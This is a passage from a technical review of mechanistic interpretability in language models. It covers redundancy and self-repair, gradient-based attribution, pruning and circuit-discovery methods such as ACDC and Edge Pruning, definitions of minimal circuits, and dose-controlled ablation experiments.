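Kramár and colleagues treat the second term as bias, but it is the useful term when looking for redundancy. In the either-or network, the single effect is 0 and the interaction is +1, so each component scores p. A small p is therefore best for estimating single effects, while a larger p is better for exposing masked components. A low upper limit obtained with a small p does not rule out masking.

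### Redundancy inside a single attention head

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found a form of self-repair that happens within a single attention head. Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their *values* (the information the head would copy from them) are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing the first position's score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if the researcher removes the first two positions' scores together.

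The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j and gⱼ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Then

∂Y/∂(score j) = sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k.

Raising one position's score takes weight from the others. If all positions with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences gⱼ − gₖ between them are 0, and the remaining positions have too little weight to matter.

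Edin and colleagues propose *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), which leaves the forward run unchanged but alters the backward pass in three ways:

- **Softer attention.** GIM divides the attention scores by 2 before recomputing the softmax, which makes the weights more even. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the values above, the formula gives the first score a gradient of 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.010. Softening changes the weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the same formula gives 0.042.
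- **Fixed normalisation.** GIM treats the normalisation scale as a constant, so the gradient no longer includes the rescaling that makes up for part of a removal.
- **Halved gradients at products.** If two factors both depend on the same input, the gradient counts that input twice. For (4x) × (5x) at x = 3, the output is 180, but multiplying the gradient by x gives 360. GIM halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two such quantities.

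Halving also corrects the gradient estimates in the both-needed network, reducing each component's estimate from 1 to 1/2 so that the two add up to 1 instead of 2.

To check whether self-repair inside attention occurs in real models, Edin and colleagues looked for influential heads in which several positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently did more damage than the two separate removals combined, and the softened gradient tracked the joint damage better than the ordinary gradient did. The counts depend on thresholds chosen for convenience, and the tests covered only cases where the theory predicts compensation.

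They then used GIM to rank connections on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tasks for methods that find circuits. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, replaces the values on the rest with values from altered prompts, and records the share of the intact model's logit difference that remains. It has two measures, which are the average of this share over circuits of different sizes and the average distance of the share from 1, where 1 means the circuit matches the whole model.

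| Ranking | Average share (higher is better) | Average distance from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients (varying the inputs) | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

A share above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen if it leaves out components that oppose the answer. GIM's clear lead on this measure could therefore come from separating helpful connections from harmful ones, as Edin and colleagues suggest. GIM has no advantage over integrated gradients on the second measure. Edin and colleagues object that this measure ranks connections by the absolute value of their scores, and so penalises methods that correctly identify harmful connections.

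GIM sometimes outperformed exact patching of one connection at a time, which attribution patching approximates. On the IOI task, the two were close in GPT-2 small (2.24 for GIM and 2.30 for exact patching), but in a small Qwen model GIM scored 2.02 and exact patching 1.21. This is some evidence that single-knockout effects are a poor target to approximate. However, neither score tests for backups. The benchmark never removes the primary components, so a circuit that contains them can score well without the backups.

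The correction for attention self-repair also seems to matter least of the three. In a related test, Edin and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt and measured how far the output fell as they removed the top-ranked ones. They dropped one modification at a time, on six datasets and five models. Leaving out the halving worsened the ranking in all 30 cases, leaving out the fixed normalisation in 22, and leaving out the softer attention in 17.

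The GIM paper also notes that softening is appropriate only when a change would affect all the redundant positions at once. If it would affect just one, the ordinary gradient is the right measure. GIM does not handle backup heads in later layers, such as those in the IOI circuit.

### Large gradients on dispensable components

In the examples so far, redundancy made gradients too small, but *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports components with large gradients and almost no single-knockout effect. The models were small transformers with 16 attention heads and four MLP layers, trained to reverse or sort short lists of numbers and tested on longer ones. Ye ranked the 20 components twice, by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights and by how much accuracy fell when each was mean-ablated.

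The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 on reversal but 0.27 on sorting. Across ten sorting models that differed only in their random starting point, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. A weight gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in the weights and ignores how much a knockout would change the component's output, so these results don't test attribution patching. But developers use gradient size to decide what to prune, and the results are a reason to avoid that.

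Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by knockout. In the sorting models, removing these components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The joint drop is about 14 times the average single drop. The paper describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but the ratio doesn't compare the joint drop with the sum of the single drops, which depends on how many components were in the set.

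The paper doesn't state that number, but it reports 35 such heads across the ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model. The single losses would then add up to about 3.5 × 3.1 = 10.9 points, making the joint loss about four times the sum. If each set contained only two components, the ratio would be seven. Sets of two are less likely, because removing the top two components in a separate test caused an average loss of 25.4 points. If some MLP layers also qualified, the sets were larger and the ratio is below four.

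A fourfold ratio still suggests masking, but the evidence varies between models. In one model, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, so the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the single losses for any set of two or more components. In another, single removals slightly improved accuracy on average, while joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye also selected these components partly for their small knockout effects, which lowers the expected sum. Finally, an answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right, and such a strict measure can create interactions by itself.

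Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components, which is true when pruning one component at a time. But the large gradients were useful for finding components that matter when others are absent, since these components turned out to be important together. A component with a large gradient but a small knockout effect is therefore worth testing jointly with others. Ye's gradients were also larger in early layers than in the last one, so comparing components within the same layer would be safer.

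### Using gradients as a first filter

A gradient ranking works best as a filter when the components are small, such as neurons or the parts of an attention head, and the prompts differ in one relevant way. Kramár and colleagues are less confident about using it for whole layers, where a replacement makes a larger change and the straight-line estimate is more likely to fail. They suggest ordinary patching there. For GPT-2 small's heads, gradients save little time because an exact conditional search takes about six seconds.

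A high score needs only an ordinary knockout to confirm it. A low score is not enough to discard a component, because substitutes can score 0. The low-scoring components therefore need a joint test:

1. Rank all components with attribution patching, recomputing the attention weights for queries and keys.
2. Knock out the top-ranked components one at a time, and drop those with no real effect.
3. Remove the low-ranked components together, in blocks if there are many, and compare each joint loss with the sum of the single losses. A large excess is a reason to search that block for substitutes.
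4. Remove the confirmed components as a primary set, compute the gradients again, and look for scores that have grown.
5. Confirm the strongest candidates with actual knockouts, as in a conditional search.

Gong and colleagues' results support the fourth step. Gradients measured only after removing the name movers identified the backups with an AUC of 0.767. Ranking heads by the change in their AtP\* scores raised the AUC to 0.938, almost the same as the 0.941 from actual knockouts. Unlike the knockout search, this method requires the researcher to specify the right answer. It can also miss backups that compensate for each other, because if two of them saturate the output once the primary set is gone, both gradients remain 0.

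## Pruning a network down to the parts it needs

Pruning removes the parts a network doesn't need. Engineers prune to make a model smaller or faster, while interpretability researchers prune to find the circuit behind one behaviour, often with a procedure that makes the model slower.

Pruning for compression can drop one of two interchangeable components, but a circuit that leaves one out is incomplete, because the original network still has that component and may be using it. A compressed model also has to run without the deleted parts, so pruning sets their output to zero, whereas circuit-finding methods usually replace it with values from a corrupted prompt.

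### Scoring once and scoring again

The simplest way to prune is to score every component once, for example by its single-knockout effect, and delete those with the lowest scores. In the either-or network, A and B both score 0, so this method deletes both and destroys the output.

Measuring again after each deletion prevents this. Once A is gone, B's effect rises from 0 to 1, so B stays. The order of testing decides which component survives:

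| Network | Kept after scoring once | Kept when re-scoring, A tested first | Kept when re-scoring, B tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or, both active | neither | B | A |
| Either-or, B dormant | neither | B | A |
| Both needed | A and B | A and B | A and B |

Either survivor is acceptable for compression, but the second row is a problem for a researcher studying the intact network. If A is tested first, the pruned network works only through the backup, which contributed nothing to the original output.

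The first version of the paper by Gong and colleagues, from July 2026, applies re-scoring to attention heads. It uses the same measure of change in the output, E, as their conditional search for backups:

1. Remove each remaining head in turn and compute E for the change this makes to the already pruned model.
2. Permanently delete the head with the smallest E.
3. Repeat until enough heads are gone.

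Removing half of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way takes 7,812 trial removals, compared with 144 for scoring once. To isolate the benefit of re-scoring, they compared this order with one based on the same measure taken only in the intact model. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (lower is better):

| Model | No heads removed | 50% removed, scored once | 50% removed, re-scored | 70% removed, scored once | 70% removed, re-scored |
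|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 47.9 | 113 | 81 | 353 | 172 |
| GPT-2 large | 29.6 | 44 | 37 | 91 | 52 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 21.9 | 38 | 35 | 66 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.2 | 91 | 54 | 1,341 | 240 |

Re-scoring usually helped, especially when many heads were missing. In GPT-2 small with half the heads removed, even scoring once by E did better than ranking heads by the size of their output (247) or by a gradient method (201). But none of these methods is a practical way to halve the number of heads without retraining, since Qwen's perplexity more than tripled even with re-scoring.

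The benefit of re-scoring does not grow steadily with model size in the reported figures, although the paper suggests that it grows because larger models have more backups to preserve. At 50%, re-scoring lowered perplexity by 28% in GPT-2 small, 16% in GPT-2 large, 8% in Pythia and 41% in Qwen. Re-scoring also responds to every kind of interaction, including changes in normalisation, so lower perplexity is only indirect evidence that re-scoring saved backups.

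The measure can also miss pairs of components that cancel each other out. Suppose one head adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Deleting the first changes the output, and deleting the second would then restore it. But E squares the change, so the second deletion looks as harmful as the first, and the method may never find that both heads can be deleted.

### Adjusting the weights that remain

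Engineers more often prune individual weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Babak Hassibi and David Stork introduced in 1992, estimates the damage from the curvature of the loss (the network's prediction error). In a fully trained network the gradient is about zero, so for small changes

change in loss ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ,

where δᵢ is the change in weight i and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Deleting weight i means setting δᵢ to −wᵢ, which costs ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ² if nothing else changes. Deleting weights i and j together adds a further Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ, which is their interaction.

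Optimal Brain Surgeon also changes the surviving weights to make up for the deleted one, choosing the changes that minimise the estimated loss. Take a network with two weights and the loss

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²,

trained to w₁ = w₂ = 1, where L is 0.

| Deleted | Loss if the other weight stays at 1 | Loss if the other weight can change |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 0, with w₂ = 2 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 0, with w₁ = 2 |
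| both | 2 | 2 |

The adjustment clearly helps with compression, but it makes the original network harder to interpret because it hides what the deleted weight was doing. In the original network w₁ supplied half of the sum, but after the adjustment, deleting it appears to have no effect. The adjustment also turns two weights that each mattered into perfect substitutes, with single effects of 0 and a joint effect of 2. A researcher who wants to know how the original network works therefore has to leave the other weights unchanged.

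*SparseGPT* (2023) applies this approach to very large models. It removed up to 60% of the weights from language models with about 175 billion parameters, in under four and a half hours and without retraining, and their perplexity hardly rose. More than 100 billion weights could therefore be removed together, provided that the remaining weights could change. Many of the removed weights may still have been useful before the pruning.

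Scoring weights one at a time also misses groups that are safe to delete only together. If the loss is ½(w₁ − w₂)² and both weights are 1, deleting either one raises the loss from 0 to 0.5, but deleting both leaves it at 0 because the weights are still equal. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to choose weights to delete together. Its selection did better than other methods when a large share of the weights was removed.

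The curvature estimate can still fail on exact substitutes. Let two weights q and b produce the either-or output q + b − qb, with a target of 1. The loss is then

L = ½(1 − q)²(1 − b)².

At q = b = 1, every second derivative is 0, so the estimated increase in loss from deleting both weights is 0, but the true increase is 0.5. The estimate leaves out the higher-order terms, which contain the whole effect. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) notes that pruning methods commonly drop these terms because they assume the candidate weights are small, which is not true here.

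### Deleting connections one at a time

For finding circuits, the standard example of re-scoring is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It prunes the connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has about 32,000:

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit, and choose a threshold τ.
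2. Take the final output and test each connection leading into it, by replacing the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. If this raises the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's by less than τ, delete the connection permanently.
4. Repeat for the components that remain, working back towards the input.

Each ACDC test starts from the current circuit, so ACDC removes one of two perfect substitutes and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting, and it affected the result in one of their experiments. They tested later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On the IOI task, this order reaches six of the eight documented backups before any of the name movers. A dormant backup in a later layer than its primary would therefore be removed, and the primary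 would stay. The opposite order could remove the primary and keep the backup.

The threshold applies to each deletion separately, so small losses can accumulate. If τ is 0.01, a hundred deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all pass, though together they would raise it by 0.9.

On the task of completing a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found. On the IOI task, every head it kept in the paper's main example belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. This is good evidence that ACDC adds few irrelevant parts, but both approaches could still have missed the same substitutes.

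ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers. It never recovered them when the measure was logit difference, because deleting a head that opposes the right answer looks like an improvement. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. A circuit without these heads could not reproduce the part of self-repair that comes from them opposing the right answer less.

### Learning which connections to keep

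Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose all the connections at once instead of testing them in sequence. They freeze the model's weights and give each connection a mask z between 0 and 1. The receiving component then gets

z × (clean value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value).

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many masks as possible to 0. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Masks on connections alone tended to leave too many connections in place, so the researchers also gave each component a mask that can remove all of that component's outgoing connections together.

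Training the masks together accounts for interactions, and the resulting circuits were much closer to the full model than those from older methods. The next table compares circuits for a varied version of the IOI task, each with about 3.4% of the connections. EAP (edge attribution patching) is the gradient method from the previous section applied to connections.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
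|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC circuit was worse than guessing on this measure. The researchers did not run ACDC on the largest dataset because it would have taken too long.

Yet even with the better optimiser, the objective still favours discarding substitutes, because a backup makes the circuit larger without improving its predictions on intact runs. Suppose that losing the output adds 1 to the loss and each connection kept adds 0.1. In the either-or network, the loss is 0.2 with both connections, 0.1 with one and 1 with neither, so the best circuit keeps only one. Setting both masks to a half doesn't reduce the penalty, which counts every mask that isn't zero.

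Bhaskar and colleagues applied their pruning method to CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, as it evaluated logical expressions. They extracted one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with worked examples. The first circuit had 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million connections and the second had 1,464. Both were within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy.

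The two circuits shared 653 connections, far more than chance would produce, and the researchers concluded that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The overlap could understate how much of the mechanism is shared, because if two connections are interchangeable, each pruning run may keep a different one.

### Recovering the discarded substitutes

ACDC and Edge Pruning both rely on noising, which misses components that can substitute for each other because when one is noised, the other preserves the output. Chen and colleagues add denoising to recover these components. They start from a small network in which A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output needs A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. Destroying the output requires removing A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂.

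The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour contains every AND and ADDER connection and one connection from each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal eliminates the behaviour contains every OR and ADDER connection and one from each AND gate. A circuit that meets both conditions must contain every connection of all three types.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find a circuit by noising.
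2. Find a second circuit by denoising, with about the same number of connections.
3. Label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

The sizes have to match because a denoising circuit that is too small will omit some ADDER connections, which the third step then labels as AND. If the denoising circuit is too large, the third step labels ADDER connections as OR instead.

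The researchers combine the noising and denoising tests to get a single circuit. In ACDC, they delete a connection only if its effects in the two tests add up to less than the threshold. In EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. In Edge Pruning, they train two sets of masks and average them.

They tested the theory on a transformer with one layer and two heads, in which they could set the gate by hand. With x as the sum of the heads' outputs, ReLU(x − 1) gives an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR gate, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each method recovered these inputs:

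| Method | OR gate, noising | OR gate, denoising | AND gate, noising | AND gate, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | neither | both | both | neither |
| ACDC | one | both | both | one |
| Edge Pruning | one | both | both | one |

These results show that the labelling step mislabels some connections when it uses ACDC or Edge Pruning. One connection of a two-input OR gate appears in both circuits, so the third step labels it as ADDER and only the other as OR. The same happens to AND gates. Only EAP avoids this error, because it finds either all of a gate or none of it. The combined circuit is unaffected, since it still contains both connections.

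The procedure also misses dormant backups, because neither noising nor denoising detects them. The primary component can then appear in both circuits and look like part of an ADDER gate, with no substitute. Something like this may have happened on the IOI task, where Chen and colleagues list the name movers' connections to the output under ADDER gates. Most of the OR gates they list are earlier in the circuit, such as one where several induction heads feed a single S-inhibition head.

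The comparison between noising and the combined method covered three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the circuit found by the combined method reduced task performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising. The difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts, because EAP finds no OR connections by noising.

If noising chooses arbitrarily between substitutes, its circuits should also vary more from run to run. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits differed. The table gives the average for noising minus the average for the combined method on the IOI task:

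| Connections in each circuit | EAP | ACDC | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 21.8 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 14.5 | 127 | 509.5 |

The noising circuits did vary more, and the gap was smallest for EAP, which involves no arbitrary choice. But the Edge Pruning figures are weaker evidence than they look, because averaging two separately trained sets of masks would reduce random variation even in a network with no OR gates.

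The combined circuits reproduced the intact model's output about as well as the noising circuits did, except with EAP, where they did much better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benefit hard to demonstrate on ordinary tests, where including substitutes doesn't raise a circuit's score.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later use the gates in *CLUE* to try to make a model forget harmful knowledge without losing other skills. They extract one circuit for the knowledge and one for a skill, then write both as logical formulas. To disable an OR gate in the harmful circuit, they must change every input, because any one can substitute for the others. For an AND gate, they need to change only one.

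A standard logic solver then looks for an assignment that disables the harmful circuit and preserves the other. It sorts the neurons into those to edit, those to leave alone and those on which the two goals conflict. The researchers report better forgetting and retention than with earlier methods for locating the relevant neurons. The method still depends on a full list of substitutes, because an OR input missing from the list could keep the harmful circuit working.

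### What counts as a minimal circuit

Researchers often describe a pruned circuit as minimal. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four meanings of the word. They call a circuit *faithful* if it matches the full network by some chosen test when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

Their example uses XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. A network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

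- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network combines all six by XOR. Two identical signals cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂.

| Type of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
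| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Removing any single component breaks the locally minimal circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough on its own. The last two circuits share no components. This network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅.

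None of these definitions requires a circuit to include substitute components. In the either-or network, A alone satisfies even the strictest definition, and so does B alone. A proof that a circuit is minimal therefore does not show that the rest of the network is irrelevant to the behaviour.

The four types also differ in how many tests it takes to find them. For n components, the halving search that Adolfi and colleagues proposed finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n tests. A single pass that deletes whatever it can, as in ACDC, takes n tests but doesn't guarantee local minimality. Repeating the pass until it deletes nothing more guarantees local minimality, but can take up to about n² tests.

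A single pruning pass produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The XOR network violates this condition because v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. Counterweights can violate it in real models for the same reason.

Hadad and colleagues restore the condition with a stricter test. The circuit must work for every value that the ablated components could take within a continuous range, including any mixture of their possible values. Such a circuit also works when an ablated component behaves normally, so adding that component back can't cause a failure.

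They prove such guarantees with software that verifies properties of neural networks, which currently limits the approach to small models. On four small vision models, only 10–47% of the circuits found by testing sample inputs stayed faithful under every small change to those inputs. The provable circuits all stayed faithful and were only slightly larger, but took minutes or most of an hour to find instead of less than a second.

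One way to find the smallest faithful circuit is to search for *blocking sets*, which are sets of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. Every faithful circuit includes at least one component from each blocking set. If adding components never breaks a circuit, the smallest set that includes at least one component from each blocking set is also the smallest faithful circuit.

In the either-or network, the search first removes A and B separately and finds no blocking set, then removes them together and finds that {A, B} is one. The smallest circuit needs only one member of that set, so A alone and B alone are each faithful circuits. In the both-needed network, {A} and {B} are separate blocking sets, so the circuit must contain both.

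The blocking sets are more useful for finding masked components than the circuit they lead to. If a blocking set has two or more components and contains no smaller blocking set, its members can substitute for each other. Hadad and colleagues searched only for sets of up to three components, so their lists would not include larger groups.

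## Telling a real backup from a side effect of the removal

A head's contribution to the right answer can grow after a removal even if the head's output stays the same. It can also grow because the head had been offsetting the output of the removed component, which is now gone. In both cases, comparing direct effects before and after the removal shows the increase that a backup would produce. Some fairly simple tests separate these explanations, but researchers still disagree about what the heads that pass them are doing.

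### Normalisation

Normalisation divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the stream is two numbers, (4, 3), and the first number supports the right answer. One head contributes 3 to that first number and another contributes the remaining 1. The stream's length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the smaller head contributes 1/5 = 0.2 to the normalised output. Removing the larger head leaves (1, 3), whose length is √10 ≈ 3.16, and the smaller head now contributes 1/3.16 ≈ 0.32.

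The smaller head's output is the same as before, although the head seems to have compensated for the removal. The removed head's direct effect was 3/5 = 0.6, but the normalised support for the right answer falls by only 0.48, from 0.8 to 0.32. Rescaling accounts for the 0.12 difference.

Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head with nothing after it except normalisation:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect),

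where S is the scale before the removal and S′ the scale after it. In the example, S/S′ is 1.58, which gives 0.58 × 0.8 − 1.58 × 0.6 = −0.48. The first term amplifies every logit the model already had, so small changes in scale can matter. If two tokens' logits are 10 apart, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the gap.

The test is to hold the scale at its intact value. In the example, the smaller head then contributes 0.2 before and after the removal, and the output falls by the full 0.6. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed in GPT-2 small, the documented backups kept about 81% of their growth, so rescaling accounted for only about a fifth of it.

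Rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can't change a contribution's sign. Head 11.2's contribution to the right answer changes from negative to positive when the name movers are removed, so something other than rescaling must be involved.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Most of the evidence on backups comes from narrow tasks such as IOI. Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, in models including GPT-2 small and medium, several Pythia models and Llama 7B. They removed one attention head at a time by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, using up to a million tokens per model. They measured self-repair as D − T, the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus its total effect, after shifting the logits to average zero.

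The measure can be negative. If removing a head that supported the right token lowers that token's logit by more than the head's direct effect, later components are also contributing less to the token. The paper calls this breakage rather than self-repair.

Most heads have little direct effect on most tokens, so they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so removing the head still lowered the correct token's logit somewhat. This is mildly reassuring for circuit research because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they would still stand out after losing part of their measured effect.

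Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of removing the head. McGrath and colleagues had found similarly poor correlations when removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had expected single heads to behave more regularly. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

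To divide up the self-repair, they added the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. On average, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure needs care for two reasons:

- **It is a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of self-repair.** If self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect, normalisation's 30% is half of the self-repair.
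- **They capped the share on each token between 0 and 100%.** Suppose normalisation restores 200% of the direct effect on three tokens out of ten and deepens the loss by 100% on the other seven. The true average is −10%, but the capped average is 30%.

Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication. The last layer of the Pythia models gives better evidence that normalisation matters. Attention and the MLP layer run side by side there, so only normalisation comes after a head, yet Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair. When they ablated one last-layer head, the normalisation scale shrank on 91% of high-effect tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though that head had been supporting it. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

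### Opposition that the removal releases

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain what GPT-2 small's negative name mover head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

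In IOI sentences, the name movers raise the logit for "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit. Removing the name movers leaves head 10.7 much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct effect rose after the removal. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, accounted for 39% of the total rise across heads.

The two suppressing heads also partly compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, head 11.10 has less of a prediction to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. Head 11.10 is therefore a kind of backup for 10.7, although both counteract the name movers.

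Rushing and Nanda found the same kind of reduced opposition in individual MLP neurons, which they call *anti-erasure*. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, they removed a head just before the final MLP layer and picked the neuron whose direct effect rose most on each token. This neuron usually opposed the correct token before the removal and opposed it less afterwards, even though the layer as a whole supported the token. But choosing the largest rise favours neurons whose direct effect was low to begin with, so this probably overstates how much of the layer's self-repair comes from reduced opposition.

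A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama 7B, the most responsive of 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated changed with the text. In the Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a fixed list of anti-erasure neurons would miss most cases.

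Freezing a component at its intact output does not distinguish released opposition from a backup. Suppose P adds 1 to a logit and N responds to P by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. A backup B that adds 0.7 only when P is missing gives the following results for comparison:

| | Intact output | P removed | P removed, N or B frozen | N or B removed from the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
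| N opposes P | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 1 |
| B replaces P | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

Freezing lowers the output by 0.7 in both rows, but the last column distinguishes them. Removing N from the intact network raises the output from 0.3 to 1, while removing B does not change it. In a transformer, N's negative direct effect in the intact run distinguishes it from B without a knockout.

Some heads show both released opposition and new support. Head 11.2 rises from −0.36 to +0.24. The rise to 0 could be released opposition, but the remaining 0.24 is new support.

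### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is a response the network already has in place, and that ablation only reveals it. They reject the view that self-repair has no single mechanism. To test their account, they vary how much of a component's signal they remove.

Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in one fact. Let a be a neuron's value on one statement and a′ its value on the partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v gives it a dose of

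λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose the neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Then m is 2, Δ is −2, and the doses for the true statement are:

| Value inserted | Dose | Signal about the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | intact |
| 2 | 0 | none |
| 1 | −1 | reversed |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | reversed and twice as strong |

Zero ablation here does much more than delete the signal. Mean ablation can also give different doses to different pairs. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 2.3, mean ablation gives this pair a dose of 0.3, but a pair with values of 2.1 and 1.9 gets a dose of 3. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation of name mover 9.6 on IOI sentences typically gave a dose close to 0, but 40% of sentence pairs got a dose outside the range −1 to +1. They think uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise in earlier work, but they leave tests beyond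 IOI to future research.

They then measure how a later component r responds, using one intervention inside another:

1. Set the primary neuron to the chosen dose on both the statement and its partner.
2. Run the partner and record r's value.
3. Run the original statement, still at that dose, with r's value replaced by the recorded one.
4. Count the resulting fall in the model's preference for the right answer as r's contribution, E.

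Repeating this at several doses gives a curve, which they find is close to a straight line between −1 and +1:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

*Own* is the part of r's contribution that doesn't depend on the primary neuron, and γ is the strength of that dependence. If γ is negative, they call r a *counterweight*. If it is positive, r is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. One neuron in Mistral 7B has an *own* value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the primary signal is gone and about 0 when it is reversed. Deleting the signal therefore removes about half of the neuron's opposition.

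### What the dose experiments found

Ahmad and colleagues ran the main test on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two primary neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. Before running any interventions, the researchers chose other neurons and parts of attention heads whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of the 81 chosen components that the primary neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

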